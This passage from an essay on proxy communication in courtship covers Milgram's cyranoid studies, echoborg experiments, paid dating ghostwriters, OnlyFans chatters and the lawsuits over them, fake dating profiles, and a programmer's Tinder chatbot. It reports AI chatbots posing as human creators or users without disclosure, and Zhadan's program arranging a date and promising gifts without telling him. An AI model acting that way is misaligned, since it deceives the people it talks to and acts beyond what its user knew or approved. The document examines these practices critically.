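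Ludwig holds that a spokesman who repeats his president's lie isn't himself lying, even if he believes the statement is false. His example is a spokesman for Richard Nixon. This view is more lenient than the Talmud's rule that an agent is responsible for a sin he commits on instructions. It seems fair when listeners know they are hearing the official line and can discount it, but Roxane doesn't know she is hearing Cyrano's words on Christian's behalf, so Cyrano can't use it as a defence. Garcia-Godinez's *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) proposes a way to hold principals and proxies responsible for what each contributes. On that approach, Christian is responsible for accepting the bargain and relying on it to marry Roxane, and Cyrano is responsible for proposing it and for staying silent for fifteen years.

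### When the proxy is a machine

Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something is an act, and that only a moral agent can answer for an act. A machine's output can therefore justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. Sparrow et al. also warn of the opposite error, in which someone ends up responsible for a claim he never made.

This may be too strict about plain facts. If a system reads Owen's calendar correctly every time, Katie has good reason to believe that he is free on Thursday, much as she would believe a thermometer. But if he has been thinking about her all week, she wants to hear that from Owen himself, even if the system would report it accurately.

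Some philosophers suggest that a machine's statements can be proxy assertions on behalf of the company that designed or runs it. This account works well enough for a bank's chatbot, because customers know whose it is. It is odd in Katie's case, because it implies that a software company told her that Owen misses her. Owen is a more natural principal, but by Ludwig's conditions he becomes one only when Katie knows that the system speaks for him. An agent that introduces itself as Owen's assistant and agrees to meet on Thursday can therefore commit him in a way that a hidden agent can't.

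### Milgram's cyranoids

Stanley Milgram, the American psychologist known for his experiments on obedience to authority, tested how likely people in Roxane's position are to notice that a speaker's words come from someone else. He named his method after the play. One person, the "cyranoid", wears a hidden earpiece and repeats, almost at once, whatever a source in another room says. A third person, who doesn't know about the earpiece, has an ordinary conversation with the cyranoid.

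In *Voices off*, Holmes and Pick (2019) trace the idea to a class exercise in 1977. The US National Science Foundation twice refused to fund research on it, and one reviewer complained of "a preoccupation with technique over theory". Milgram eventually ran two small studies with $5,000 from his university.

In one of these experiments, 20 people each interviewed one of four speakers, aged 16 to 32, who repeated what Milgram told them by radio. None of the interviewers guessed this. Some had liked the person they met and felt a sense of loss on learning that no such person existed. Milgram reported these results in a 1984 conference talk, but he left out that eight of the 20 had suspected the speaker of working for the experimenters, which makes the illusion a good deal weaker than he implied.

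In the other study, panels of teachers interviewed boys of 11 and 12 who were repeating Milgram's answers. No teacher guessed this, though one noticed an earpiece and supposed that the boy was hard of hearing. Milgram had hoped for questions about Freud, but some of the teachers asked about fractions. Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, reports that the teachers placed one sixth-grader, Jason, at twelfth-grade level in art when Milgram was speaking through him and at eighth-grade level when he spoke for himself. In social studies, Milgram's answers raised him only from ninth-grade level to tenth.

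Milgram's first study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how many people would be suspicious of an ordinary stranger. Corti and Alex Gillespie added one in a study at the London School of Economics. Forty adults each talked for ten minutes with the same 26-year-old man. For half of them he spoke for himself, and for the other half he repeated the words of a 23-year-old woman next door. Nobody in either group thought he was relaying words he received by radio. Three of the 20 who heard the man's own words thought he was following a script, compared with one of the 20 who heard the woman's.

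Their second study put 72 people into 16 panels, each of which spent 20 minutes interviewing either a 12-year-old actor or a 37-year-old professor. In half the interviews, the person being interviewed spoke the other's words. One person in each of the four groups of 18 ticked the statement that the interviewee was relaying messages received by radio. Two of those groups had interviewed someone who was speaking for himself, so the people who ticked it did no better than guessing.

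The interviewers also chose their questions to suit the person they saw. On a five-point scale of difficulty, their questions to the boy averaged 2.0 when he spoke for himself and 2.6 when the professor supplied his answers. The professor's own turns averaged 72 words when he spoke as himself and 17 when he spoke through the boy. People who have no suspicions rarely ask the question that would expose a stand-in, and the stand-in adjusts to what they expect, so it is a little unfair to tell Katie that she could have asked.

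Milgram also wondered whether a source would say things he would never say in person, since someone else had to face the reaction. His university's ethics committee approved the research on terms that ruled out testing this, at least at first. The psychologist Jerome Bruner, one of the funding reviewers, worried that passing on someone else's messages was bound to affect the person with the earpiece. Owen is in that position in a chatbot romance. After two weeks of sending Katie tender messages he didn't write, he may feel committed to her or feel like a fraud, and either could change how he treats her.

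### Echoborgs

In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced the human source with a chatbot and had people speak its words. They called the combination of person and chatbot an "echoborg". A researcher typed what the visitor said into the chatbot and read its replies into a microphone. A young woman heard them through an earpiece and repeated them aloud.

The first of three experiments was a Turing test with 82 people, half of them judges, and the chatbot Cleverbot. All 21 judges who conversed by text correctly identified the chatbot. When two women spoke the replies aloud, 18 of 20 judges still did, although they rated the chatbot as more human, at 4.1 out of 10 compared with 2.1 by text.

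In the second, 58 people were told that the person they were talking to was either relaying a chatbot's words or only pretending to. The words always came from the chatbot Cleverbot. Of the 28 people who met the speaker in person, 22 decided that she was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read the replies on a screen.

The third comes closest to Katie's situation, because the 41 participants didn't know that a machine might be involved. They expected to talk to another volunteer for ten minutes. Of the 21 who read the replies on a screen, 14 said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a computer. Only three of the 20 who sat opposite a woman said so. But 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and on average they felt less comfortable than the people who had used the screen. Some thought she was very shy or had a disability that affected how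 she communicated.

These results come from older chatbots. Cleverbot and the other two programs in the third experiment, Mitsuku and Rose, failed to follow the conversation after a few turns, and *The Body That Speaks*, a 2016 article by Gillespie and Corti, attributes the strange impression to the programs rather than the method. Current models can pass for human by text, so Katie would get far less warning from the screen than those 14 people did. In person, a date with an earpiece would still have to hide the delay, which averaged about four to six seconds in 2015, when a researcher had to do the typing that software can now handle.

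All the participants were talking to strangers, so, as Discover's *Cyranoids* points out, the experiments don't show whether friends or relatives would notice if someone they knew was speaking another person's words. In Rostand's play, Roxane has known Cyrano since childhood and still takes fifteen years to recognise the letters as his, but the plot requires that delay.

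## Paid staff who flirt under a client's name

Companies now sell monthly services in which staff flirt on dating apps under a client's name, without having met the client or the matches. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, a writer in Montreal, worked for one of them, ViDA (Virtual Dating Assistants), and described the job in a 2018 Quartz article, *You could be flirting on dating apps with paid impersonators*. Every morning she logged into the Tinder account of a 45-year-old Texan and flirted with his matches, who thought they were talking to him.

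### How ViDA found its clients a date

Scott Valdez, who had worked in sales, got the idea for ViDA in 2009, when he was working 60 to 70 hours a week and found someone on Craigslist to use dating sites for him because he had no time. By 2018 the company employed 80 people and charged clients between $495 and $1,695 a month. Harvey's *Virtual Dating Assistant Describes Role in Quartz Article* quotes ViDA's website, which told prospective clients that the dates themselves "are never a problem for you" and that their real difficulty was meeting the right women.

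Several employees worked on each client's account.

1. The client answered about 50 questions and gave a 90-minute interview. Female employees ranked his photographs by attractiveness.
2. A "profile writer" turned his answers into a dating profile, following strict guidelines and reusing stock phrases.
3. A "matchmaker" sent opening lines to hundreds of women on several dating sites. The client approved the wording first.
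4. A "closer" logged in as the client at least twice a day and answered the women who replied, aiming for a phone number. If a woman hadn't given hers by the third message, the closer moved on.
5. ViDA emailed the client every week with the numbers. "Platinum" clients also learned when and where to turn up for a date that the closer had arranged.

As a closer, Stuart-Ulin earned $1.75 for each phone number and $12 an hour for work such as rereading a client's questionnaire, but nothing for time spent waiting for replies.

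The opening line is at the third level of delegation, because the client sees it before it goes out. The conversation that follows is at the fourth, and he may know nothing about it until the weekly email. ViDA also chooses whom to contact, because he has asked for women who love cats or can cook without naming anyone.

### What the women learned about the client

One of ViDA's manuals had a chapter called "Don't Lie", on the practical grounds that a woman who expects a six-foot astronaut will notice when a shorter insurance salesman arrives. Writing as her client, Stuart-Ulin told one match that she had seen Pink Floyd in 1977. The client had, but Stuart-Ulin was born in 1992. Cyrano's words under the balcony, by contrast, were true of him but not of Christian.

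The company didn't apply the rule strictly. Valdez told Quartz that ViDA might add an inch or two to a client's height, or take a year or two off his age, if he asked. One 33-year-old client wanted to appear as 25 "to attract younger ladies". Stuart-Ulin wrote to ask about the company's policy but never got an answer.

A match may not discover on a first date that the client's manner in messages was false, though she would probably notice a lie about his height. While Stuart-Ulin was still in training, a match wrote that she had just had the family dog put down. Stuart-Ulin drafted a message of sympathy, but her instructor crossed it out and wrote, "Alpha Males don't apologize." They sent a cheerful story about the client's own two dogs instead, and three exchanges later the woman gave her number.

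She probably took that reply as evidence of how the man treats someone who is sad, but it came from a sales manual. The kinder draft would also have misled her, perhaps more seriously, because she would have credited him with sympathy over a dog he had never heard of.

Meredith Golden, a New York ghostwriter who charged about £700 a month and took at most 12 clients, says in The Independent's *The woman who gets paid to flirt on dating apps* that the exchanges are "so surface level" that they don't worry her. She thinks anything beyond marriage, children and hobbies should wait until the date. She has a point, since a woman who has swapped a few jokes with a ghostwriter hasn't lost much. But Golden controls only her own side of the conversation. The woman with the dog had no reason to keep things superficial, because she thought she was writing to a man she might go out with. Jennifer, a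 24-year-old who spoke to The Independent, would be "outraged" to learn that a man she was seeing hadn't even swiped right on her himself.

### After the phone number

A closer's work ended once the woman gave her number. A colleague whom Stuart-Ulin calls Doug told her that many clients never called the women who had become emotionally engaged. Some clients received so many numbers that they could ignore them, and the staff nicknamed these men "Cash Cows". A woman who heard nothing might send another, upset message through the app, but the closer was no longer allowed to reply. "I am creating these bitter women out there," Doug said. He began unmatching women as soon as he had his commission, because he found that easier.

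Clients could also lose out. ViDA charged a monthly fee for as long as a client stayed single, and it paid its closers for phone numbers whether or not the match was good. When Stuart-Ulin got her first female client, she questioned the men closely, decided that none of them fitted the woman's description, and collected no numbers in the first week. Her managers reprimanded her and gave the account to another closer, who overnight got seven numbers from men Stuart-Ulin had already rejected. Valdez said the company reassigns writers whose style doesn't suit a client.

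Stuart-Ulin left soon afterwards. Her first pay cheque had sent her back to bed in a "guilt-ridden panic". She had grown suspicious of the men she matched with on her own dating account, and had also started to want a dating assistant herself.

The journalist thought the work was legal in the United States, Canada and Britain as long as the client agreed to it and the closer didn't harass anyone, reveal a client's secrets or ask for money, though hers was not a legal opinion. In her account, enforcement was left to the dating sites, some of which, such as OkCupid, ban third parties from opening accounts. ViDA's closers were people, but a programmer has since used a chatbot to do much the same job for him on Tinder.

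### Chatters who write as OnlyFans creators

OnlyFans is a subscription site, known mainly for sexual content, where fans pay creators for photographs, videos and private messages. The conversation is a large part of what the fan is buying, whereas a ViDA client pays for a stand-in to talk to someone else as a way of getting him a date.

*Infinni Innovations SA v OFMS Limited and others* (Saini, 2026) is an English High Court judgment in a dispute between two companies that sell software to OnlyFans agencies. The judge explains that successful creators don't write their own messages but hire agencies, which employ "chatters" to write as the creator. His account is provisional because the case hadn't reached trial, but it draws on evidence from both companies and from an agency called Typa.

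Typa manages 50 creators, who have more than a million fans between them. Its copywriters write about three new scripts per creator each week. Chatters work in shifts around the clock. They paste in approved scripts and, where the agency allows it, fill in the blanks with details about the fan. One sample script greets "Ryan", mentions that he liked yesterday's gym pictures and offers him the full video for £25.

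The details come from "fan notes", a file the agency keeps on each subscriber. The notes on one man, Brian, record that he is 40, single and living with his parents. A demonstration file on "David" lists his monthly salary, how much he usually tips and his paydays. According to Saini, such notes are meant to help a chatter "extract maximum financial benefits" from him. A chatter relies heavily on this description of the man reading the messages, unlike Wellyanto and colleagues' system, which needed a long description of the man it was imitating.

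These files can end up with other companies. One of the software companies admitted copying fan notes from the other's servers, and investigators found that it had extracted 271,395 fan profiles between July and December 2025. The companies disputed whether the notes were confidential to the firm that stored them or to the agencies and creators who used its software. The files included fans' salaries and birthdays, but the fans were not parties to the case.

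Most chatters earn little. In *‘Icky and heartbreaking’*, a BBC report from March 2026, Vallance describes a woman in the Philippines who earned less than $2 an hour pretending to be models who were paid far more. Kamal, who works in the business in Pakistan, told VICE that chatters there and in India and the Philippines work eight-hour shifts and cover three or four creators' inboxes at a time. He thinks fans don't much care if the tone changes.

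### What subscribers say they paid for

In July 2024 five subscribers filed a lawsuit in California, N.Z. v. Fenix, against the company behind OnlyFans and several agencies. The subscribers point out that OnlyFans advertises "authentic relationships" with creators and lists "Direct message with this user" among the benefits of subscribing. *OnlyFans Lawsuit Alleges Subscribers Unknowingly Talk with Paid 'Chatters'* summarises their complaint, which alleges that chatters never reveal who they are and, if a fan asks, falsely say they are the creator.

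Edwards (2024) reported for the website Top Class Actions that one plaintiff, B.L., says he spent up to $25,000 over four years. N.Z. shared photos, videos and personal information without knowing that an agency's staff would see them.

M. Brunner and J. Fry, two former subscribers from Illinois, later brought a similar suit there. Fry had joined mainly for friendly conversation and to share pictures of his cooking, according to Court Watch. He grew suspicious because of mistakes and contradictions in the messages. Both men also doubted that a creator with 700,000 fans could write so many messages herself, though they offered no direct proof that chatters had written to them. Both say that if they had known, they would have paid less or not subscribed at all. If they would still have subscribed at a lower price, their complaint is closer to one about being overcharged, because chatters wouldn't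 have been a deal-breaker.

OnlyFans has said that creators may hire any photographers, managers and agencies they like, and that none of these work on its behalf. Saini describes fans as believing that they are in a personal dialogue with the creator, and the agencies' scripts are there to maintain that belief. Calling the messages a performance, like an actress speaking lines she didn't write, would be a good defence if fans knew about the writers. A fan who enjoys the pretence could still be told once, when he subscribes, that other people may write the messages.

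### What the courts have decided

The first rulings were about where subscribers could sue, because the OnlyFans terms of service send disputes to the English courts. In April 2025 Judge Fred Slaughter declined to enforce that clause against the California plaintiffs in N.Z. v. Fenix. He wrote that sending them to England would "substantially diminish" their rights to bring a class action (Bloomberg Law, *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California*, 2025). That reasoning didn't help the three plaintiffs who lived in other states.

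In the Illinois suit, by contrast, a federal court upheld the clause, so the subscribers must bring their claims in England, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (September 2025). The Village Voice's *OnlyFans, Chatter Scams, and the Long Road to England* identifies the subscribers as Brunner and Fry. It also quotes Brian Berkey, a professor of ethics at the Wharton business school, who calls the use of chatters "a paradigm case of a deceptive business practice". The Illinois judge did not need to decide whether the practice was deceptive.

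In December 2025 Slaughter dismissed the Californian complaint but let the plaintiffs rewrite it. Goldman explains why in *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*. Section 230, a US law that shields websites from most liability for what their users say, protected OnlyFans from claims that it had helped agencies and fans to communicate. It didn't protect the company from claims about its own promises. Those failed because the terms of service were the whole contract, so promises elsewhere on the site didn't count, and because OnlyFans had disclosed that third parties might be involved. A wiretapping claim failed because the chatters read messages after they had arrived, not while they were being sent.

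One of the plaintiffs' lawyers had used ChatGPT to help draft the briefs without telling her colleagues, and four briefs contained errors. The judge ordered the plaintiffs' law firm, Hagens Berman, to pay $10,000 and the lawyer to pay $3,000.

Slaughter ruled on the rewritten complaint on 19 May 2026. At this stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The results below come from Tushnet's *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* and Internet Cases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part*.

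| Claim | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Racketeering | Failed for good | Section 230 protected OnlyFans, and the plaintiffs didn't show a coordinated criminal enterprise |
| Fraud | Failed for good | OnlyFans had disclosed the use of third parties, and the plaintiffs didn't specify which false statements each of them saw and relied on |
| Breach of contract, against OnlyFans | Mostly failed for good, but the plaintiffs may rewrite two versions | The offer of direct messages was not in the terms, and fans can't enforce the separate terms that creators accept |
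| Unfair competition, against the agencies | Failed, but the plaintiffs may rewrite it | They didn't identify specific statements by the agencies |
| Video privacy, against OnlyFans | Failed | Section 230 applied, and the plaintiffs didn't adequately allege that OnlyFans knew |
| Video privacy, against the agencies | Survived | The plaintiffs adequately alleged that agencies knowingly showed chatters who had watched what |

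The surviving claim rests on the Video Privacy Protection Act, which forbids a video provider to knowingly disclose what an identifiable customer has watched. The plaintiffs say they gave their full names and photos of their faces in the chats, and that the agencies let chatters see these alongside the videos each man had requested. Because the claim concerns who saw the records, it would be much the same if every chatter had introduced herself honestly.

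So the rulings leave open whether chatters wrote to these men, and whether hiding the chatters was wrong. The fraud claim came closest to the second question, and it failed partly because OnlyFans had mentioned third parties. I don't think such a notice is adequate disclosure in the ordinary sense. "Third party" could also mean a photographer, so the notice doesn't tell a fan that someone other than the creator is writing to him. It is also little use to a man who asks outright and gets a false answer.

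### Software in place of chatters

Some agencies had started to replace their chatters with AI before any of these rulings. Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to* (2024) found agencies using AI to exchange sexual messages with subscribers. Vendors advertised the software openly to agencies, but subscribers weren't told. One agency, NEO, ran its own chatbot, FlirtFlow. Futurism pointed out that such use broke the OnlyFans terms of service. That December, Gülen's *Your OnlyFans partner might be AI* (2024) cited a WIRED report that AI was increasingly taking over the chatters' work.

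The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests a partial shift to AI. In 2025 chatters told Rest of World that their sales quotas were soaring and that they could be out of work once AI improved. Typa's evidence to the High Court in early 2026 still describes human chatters working in shifts, and the chatter in the BBC report was also human. None of these sources gives a figure for how many chatters have lost their jobs.

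Low wages may explain some of the delay. Wellyanto and colleagues paid four cents a reply for an old model, so 50 replies would cost $2, about what the woman in the Philippines earned in an hour. But if AI keeps getting cheaper, the software will soon cost less than the worker, and scripts have already reduced much of the chatter's job to filling in blanks.

A fan would be wrong about who was writing to him whether the agency used paid staff or software. If he found out it was software, he might be bothered that nobody had read his secrets, rather than that a stranger had. Switching from staff to software could also change the agency's legal duties, since laws that require a bot to identify itself don't cover a person pretending to be someone else.

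### Profiles with no partner behind them

The Texan was a real man, and a woman who gave him her number had some chance of meeting him. The OnlyFans creator is real too, and she or her agency chose to use chatters. On some other sites, staff run the profile and nobody is available to date.

An undercover reporter for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) worked for one such business, Texting Factory. At one point the reporter posed as "PaintStrokes", aged 58, and had five minutes to answer a 62-year-old man who was describing how he found out his partner was unfaithful. The reply had to make him curious, or hopeful of a meeting, so that he would write again. Some of the operators the journalists interviewed were men, but they always posed as women.

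An invented name is harder to doubt when there is a face to go with it. In 2026 ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, described dating sites where the photographs and videos show real people. Maria, a divorced woman of 51 in Cyprus, spent nearly two years writing to "Dan, 45" on a site called AmoLatina. She paid by the minute to chat and paid separately to send an email or open a video. Dan sent videos in which he used her name, but he never agreed to a live call. When she questioned this, the site sent her a recorded video of him sitting on a bench.

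Maria traced the pictures to a Brazilian model. By then she had spent $61,141 on Dan and two other profiles. She still believes she was talking to the model some of the time, but accepts that at other times it may have been paid operators.

A Colombian model told ICIJ that a photographer paid her about $83 for her first profile pictures and that she never chatted to anyone. "They just use our image," she said. She added that if a man wanted proof that a woman was real, the recruiters asked her for a new photograph to send him.

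Social Discovery Group, whose network includes AmoLatina, denies employing models or chat operators. It told ICIJ that every profile must belong to a real person who uses it personally. The group pays outside marketing firms to find people who use its sites for free, but says those firms may not write messages for them. ICIJ's interviews and documents cast serious doubt on these denials, though they don't establish who typed any particular message to Maria.

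There is also some evidence of AI use on these sites. In May 2026 the Russian news outlet Verstka reported on Web Flex, a company in Georgia whose operators posed as ordinary users on two of the group's sites and used AI to produce photographs, videos and voice messages. Dating.com, one of the two, denied working with such companies, and the group told ICIJ it had hired an outside firm to investigate. Another company, ChatOS, advertises a browser extension with an "autopilot" that keeps chatting when the user is offline. Social Discovery Group says it didn't develop the tool and that it bans such automation.

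The Colombian model had agreed only to the use of her pictures. Nobody had authorised the courtship, because nobody behind the profile wanted a date. Roxane was wrong about which of two men had written to her, but both loved her, whereas a man writing to the model's profile is wrong to think that the woman in the pictures is interested in him at all. If ViDA had told its clients' matches about the closers, some would probably have met the client anyway, but a customer who learned the truth from an operator would have no reason to send another message.

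OnlyFans falls somewhere between the two. The creator is a real person and earns money from the chats, but they don't lead to a date where the fan could find out what she is like. A ViDA "Cash Cow" who never calls is hardly more available than Dan was, though the woman waiting to hear from him has probably lost a few days and no money.

Refunds don't undo all of the harm. AmoLatina offered Maria 1,500 euros, which she declined. Melanie, an Australian, spent $136,000 on another of the group's sites while ill with breast cancer. She sued and says she got all the money back, but by then she had suffered a complete breakdown.

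Someone who suspects they are talking to a paid operator can ask for a live call or a way to talk outside the site. Dimitri Berezniakov, founder of a service that checks dating profiles, told ICIJ that an honest site lets its customers move to direct contact once they have connected. An operator who is paid by the message has to prevent that, unlike ViDA's closers, who earned their commission by getting a woman's phone number.

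## The programmer whose chatbot courted women on Tinder

ViDA needed several employees to flirt on behalf of one client. Aleksandr Zhadan, a programmer in Moscow, says he wrote a program that did much the same work for him on Tinder and found him a fiancée. He was 23 when he told the story in a thread on X in January 2024. The thread drew more than 7 million views, according to Gateway to Russia's *Russian programmer finds true love with ChatGPT*.

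### Zhadan's account

After a relationship ended in 2021, Zhadan spent hours on Tinder and went on dates that led nowhere. In 2022 he and a friend got access to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. His first program liked any profile with at least two photographs, and GPT-3 then wrote to the women who matched with him. He told it that it was a guy talking to a girl for the first time and should ask her out, but not immediately. Saleem recounts in *This Russian Used OpenAI’s GPT-4 To Find the Perfect Date on Tinder* that GPT-3 often forgot what a woman had told it earlier in the same conversation.

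The program also made worse mistakes, such as inviting one woman to Bitsa Park, a Moscow forest where a serial killer had dumped his victims' bodies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian IT developer finds future bride on Tinder using AI*. Oddity Central reports that another woman waited more than an hour and a half for a date the program had arranged without telling Zhadan, and that he still regrets it. According to Gizmodo's *This Guy Used ChatGPT to Talk to 5,000 Women on Tinder*, he put one woman off by arriving at a date empty-handed, unaware that the program had promised chocolate and flowers.

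When ChatGPT came out, he rebuilt the program. He gave it his own past chats to imitate, and more than 4,000 profiles he had already liked so it could learn his taste. It skipped women who mentioned star signs or religion, made pro-war statements, or posted photographs with alcohol. It also held back questionable messages, and he approved some of these himself. Later he connected it to Telegram and his Google Calendar so it could arrange dates on its own.

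Karina Vyalshakaeva matched with him in December 2022, and she says she was talking to ChatGPT for the first few months. After a few dates with her, he stopped the program from writing to other women. They moved in together in 2023.

He then had the program summarise his chats with her and suggest how to improve the relationship. One day it suggested that he propose. He thought this was a mistake, because he had never told it that he wanted to get married. But Vyalshakaeva had said she wanted to go to a wedding, and the program had inferred that she would prefer a wedding of her own. He proposed, and she accepted.

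Unlike Cyrano, who took over more and more of Christian's courtship, Zhadan's program did less of his over time, starting at the fourth level of delegation and ending as a coach. Zhadan told Perchatkin, in *Of course, she was shocked*, that he always replied himself at important emotional moments. Even as a coach, the program read everything Vyalshakaeva wrote to him.

### Where the accounts conflict

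Gizmodo reports that Zhadan went on more than 100 dates, and Perchatkin gives about the same number, but Novaya Gazeta Europe and Oddity Central report 12. According to his own posts, which TweakTown quotes in translation, one version of the program liked 353 profiles and got 278 matches. It kept talking to 160 of those women, and he met 12. Both totals could be right if other versions arranged the rest of the dates.

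The figure of 5,239 women is also ambiguous. Saleem reports that the later version had 4,886 matches, and adding the 353 profiles from the earlier one gives exactly 5,239. If that is how Zhadan reached his total, it includes some women whom the program liked but never talked to.

The programmer wrote in his posts that he started with GPT-3, which is probably correct. Gizmodo reports that he started with GPT-2, an older and much weaker model.

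The accounts differ most on when Vyalshakaeva found out. Gizmodo puts it a few months into the relationship, Gateway to Russia two months before the proposal, Novaya Gazeta Europe in late 2023, and Oddity Central about a year before the thread. According to Deccan Herald, she learned only when the couple applied to marry at the registry office. She may have learned different things at different times. Global Village Space's *Man uses ChatGPT to find wife* reports that Zhadan delayed telling her that the program had prompted him to propose.

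Many readers doubted the whole story. Zhadan's 278 matches from 353 likes would be a 79% success rate, while the usual estimates for Tinder run from 4% to 14%. Russia's shortage of single men might explain some of that gap, but hardly all. On Manifold, a site where people bet on whether claims are true, the market on his story opened at around 50% and settled at about 15%. Several traders had argued in detail that the full story was implausible and that he had at least recreated some of his material afterwards.

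He also stood to gain from attention. A year earlier he had become famous in Russia for getting a degree with a thesis ChatGPT wrote, and he went on to make videos as an AI expert. Futurism wondered whether the couple had invented the story "for clout".

The market price measures only what the traders believed. Vyalshakaeva confirmed the central claim in an interview, but she is not a neutral witness. The numbers are the weakest part of the story. Current AI agents could do everything Zhadan describes, though, so the case is worth judging even if he exaggerated.

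### What Vyalshakaeva thought of it

Vyalshakaeva told Gizmodo that she was shocked but not angry. She thought people use their first conversations on Tinder mostly to learn about each other's interests, hopes and perhaps philosophies, and that the chatbot did that perfectly well. It mattered to her that Zhadan had spent a lot of time making it personal. She thought the chatbot was useful when he was busy, and that how well they got on in real life counted most.

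She also said it would go wrong if the chatbot told a match one thing and its user said another in person. That is a sensible test. By that standard, the promised flowers were a bigger failure than a joke Zhadan hadn't written, because the chatbot had made a promise he didn't keep. His writing style didn't fully pass the test either. He told Perchatkin that the chatbot answered "super sweetly" and that he doesn't write like that himself. She evidently didn't mind the difference once she had met him.

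Other people in her position have minded a lot. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) describes co-founder Lennart Ante's interviews with 45 dating app users. Twenty-three wrote with AI, and many of them felt it helped them sound more like themselves. The other 22 had received messages they knew or suspected were AI-written, and they used words such as "violated" and "duped". One man had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that her words were scripted.

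He had treated the woman's style as part of who she was, whereas Vyalshakaeva wanted facts about Zhadan, which a program could report correctly. Ante's interviews can't show which reaction is more common, because he recruited people from online dating communities who already had a story to tell about AI. But the interviews show that Zhadan couldn't have assumed his matches would react as Vyalshakaeva did.

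### Whether her acceptance makes up for the deception

Even if Vyalshakaeva doesn't object, Zhadan may still have wronged her. He acted before he knew what she would think, and even a correct guess wouldn't have given him her permission. Dougherty (2014) imagines knowing that Alfred will later say it would have been fine to pierce his ear. Piercing it today is still wrong, because Alfred hasn't consented.

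Some philosophers think that people can consent to something after it has happened. Chwang defends this idea but thinks equating later consent with gratitude is a poor strategy. He also quotes a critic who finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove a right that a person had earlier. If later consent did work that way, the right not to be deceived would protect people very little, because anyone could deceive a match now and hope that she consented later.

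Gratitude is a particularly bad guide here because the deception helped to produce it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls relying on gratitude in this way *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, which is also the title of her 2009 article. Suppose a friend lies to get Katie to a party, and she meets her future husband there. She may be glad for the rest of her life that she went, and still reasonably tell her friend never to lie to her again.

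Vyalshakaeva can decide whether to hold the early messages against Zhadan, and since she has accepted what he did, nobody else needs to stay angry on her behalf. Once she knew, she was also making an informed choice to be with him, so it matters when she found out. If he told her two months before the proposal, she knew his methods when she agreed to marry him. If she found out at the registry office, she had already said yes, and backing out would have been much harder.

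Her reaction is weaker evidence of what she would have said at the start, in December 2022, when Zhadan was only a match on an app. By the time she learned the truth, she knew him well, and leaving him would have meant losing someone she loved.

Her acceptance also doesn't extend to the other women. She is the only recipient whose opinion reached the press, and because she agreed to marry him, her view may not be typical. The woman who waited an hour and a half might have seen the program differently. Zhadan also had it build profiles of women from their conversations, and after each date he added a review of what he had liked and disliked. None of the accounts describes him telling the other women about any of this before he posted the thread, so some of them may have learned about it from X, if at all.

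### The cost of courting thousands at once

Most of these women probably lost very little, perhaps a few minutes chatting with a man who didn't write back. But small losses add up when one person can impose them on thousands of people. Zhadan told Gateway to Russia that the project took him about 120 hours and $1,432 in AI model fees, or 82 seconds and 27 cents for each of the 5,239 women. If 5,000 women each spent ten minutes on his program, that comes to more than 800 hours of their time.

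In *Experts warn of an ‘intimate authenticity crisis’*, McKeever and Brunning (2025) worry that bots will let some men claim the attention of many women at once, which a man who writes his own messages doesn't have time to do. The two academics, who work on the ethics of online dating, also predict that sincere users will struggle to find like-minded people on an app full of AI-written material. They expect women to carry more of this burden, since women already deal with more time-wasting and harassment on dating apps.

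Economists have measured something similar in hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring an application to the job took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. An application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. After AI made tailoring easy, it stopped predicting who would do the job well. In a simulated market where written applications carried no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

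*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site after it introduced a tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs.

A thoughtful question on a dating app works much like a tailored letter. If a man asked Katie which part of Wales she had walked in, she could once infer that he had read her message and was interested enough to reply. Now his software may have read it and replied for him. She can't look up his past relationships the way an employer looks up past jobs, so she would have to phone or meet him to find out whether he is interested.

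People may keep trusting messages for some time after the messages stop being informative. In late 2024, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) showed 647 Americans an email and asked what they thought of the sender. Participants who heard nothing about AI rated him as highly as those told he had written every word himself. Those told AI had written it rated him far lower. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message of their own in the previous two weeks. None of the emails was romantic, and people may have become warier since.

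Some of Ante's interviewees looked for signs that a match was using a chatbot, such as replies that were too polished or came too fast. A few put typing errors or slang into their messages to see whether the match would copy them. One found this checking exhausting. They had also begun to distrust people who simply write well, so other people's chatbots harm honest users too.

### The case for letting a program do the chatting

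Defenders of such programs reply that dating apps wasted people's time long before AI. Warwick Business School describes a "boredom cycle", in which bored people open an app, have dull conversations and become more bored. Emilia, a 41-year-old divorced mother with a demanding job, told the Polish site naTemat (*ChatGPT odpowiada za mnie na Tinderze, faceci są zachwyceni*) that looking for a partner on Tinder is like a second job. She lets an AI chatbot help because she doesn't have time for the hours of chat before a meeting.

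Damona Hoffman, a dating coach who spoke to Gizmodo, thinks a program that gets people to a real meeting faster is more authentic than a "never-ending text thread". Zhadan similarly argues that he saved himself more than five years, and saved time for the women less suited to him.

The argument is strongest for his filters. A woman the program skipped because of her star sign lost nothing she was entitled to, and neither she nor he wasted an evening. The argument is also fairly strong for the women who met him soon after matching, since they probably learned more about him in an hour over coffee than they would have from a month of messages.

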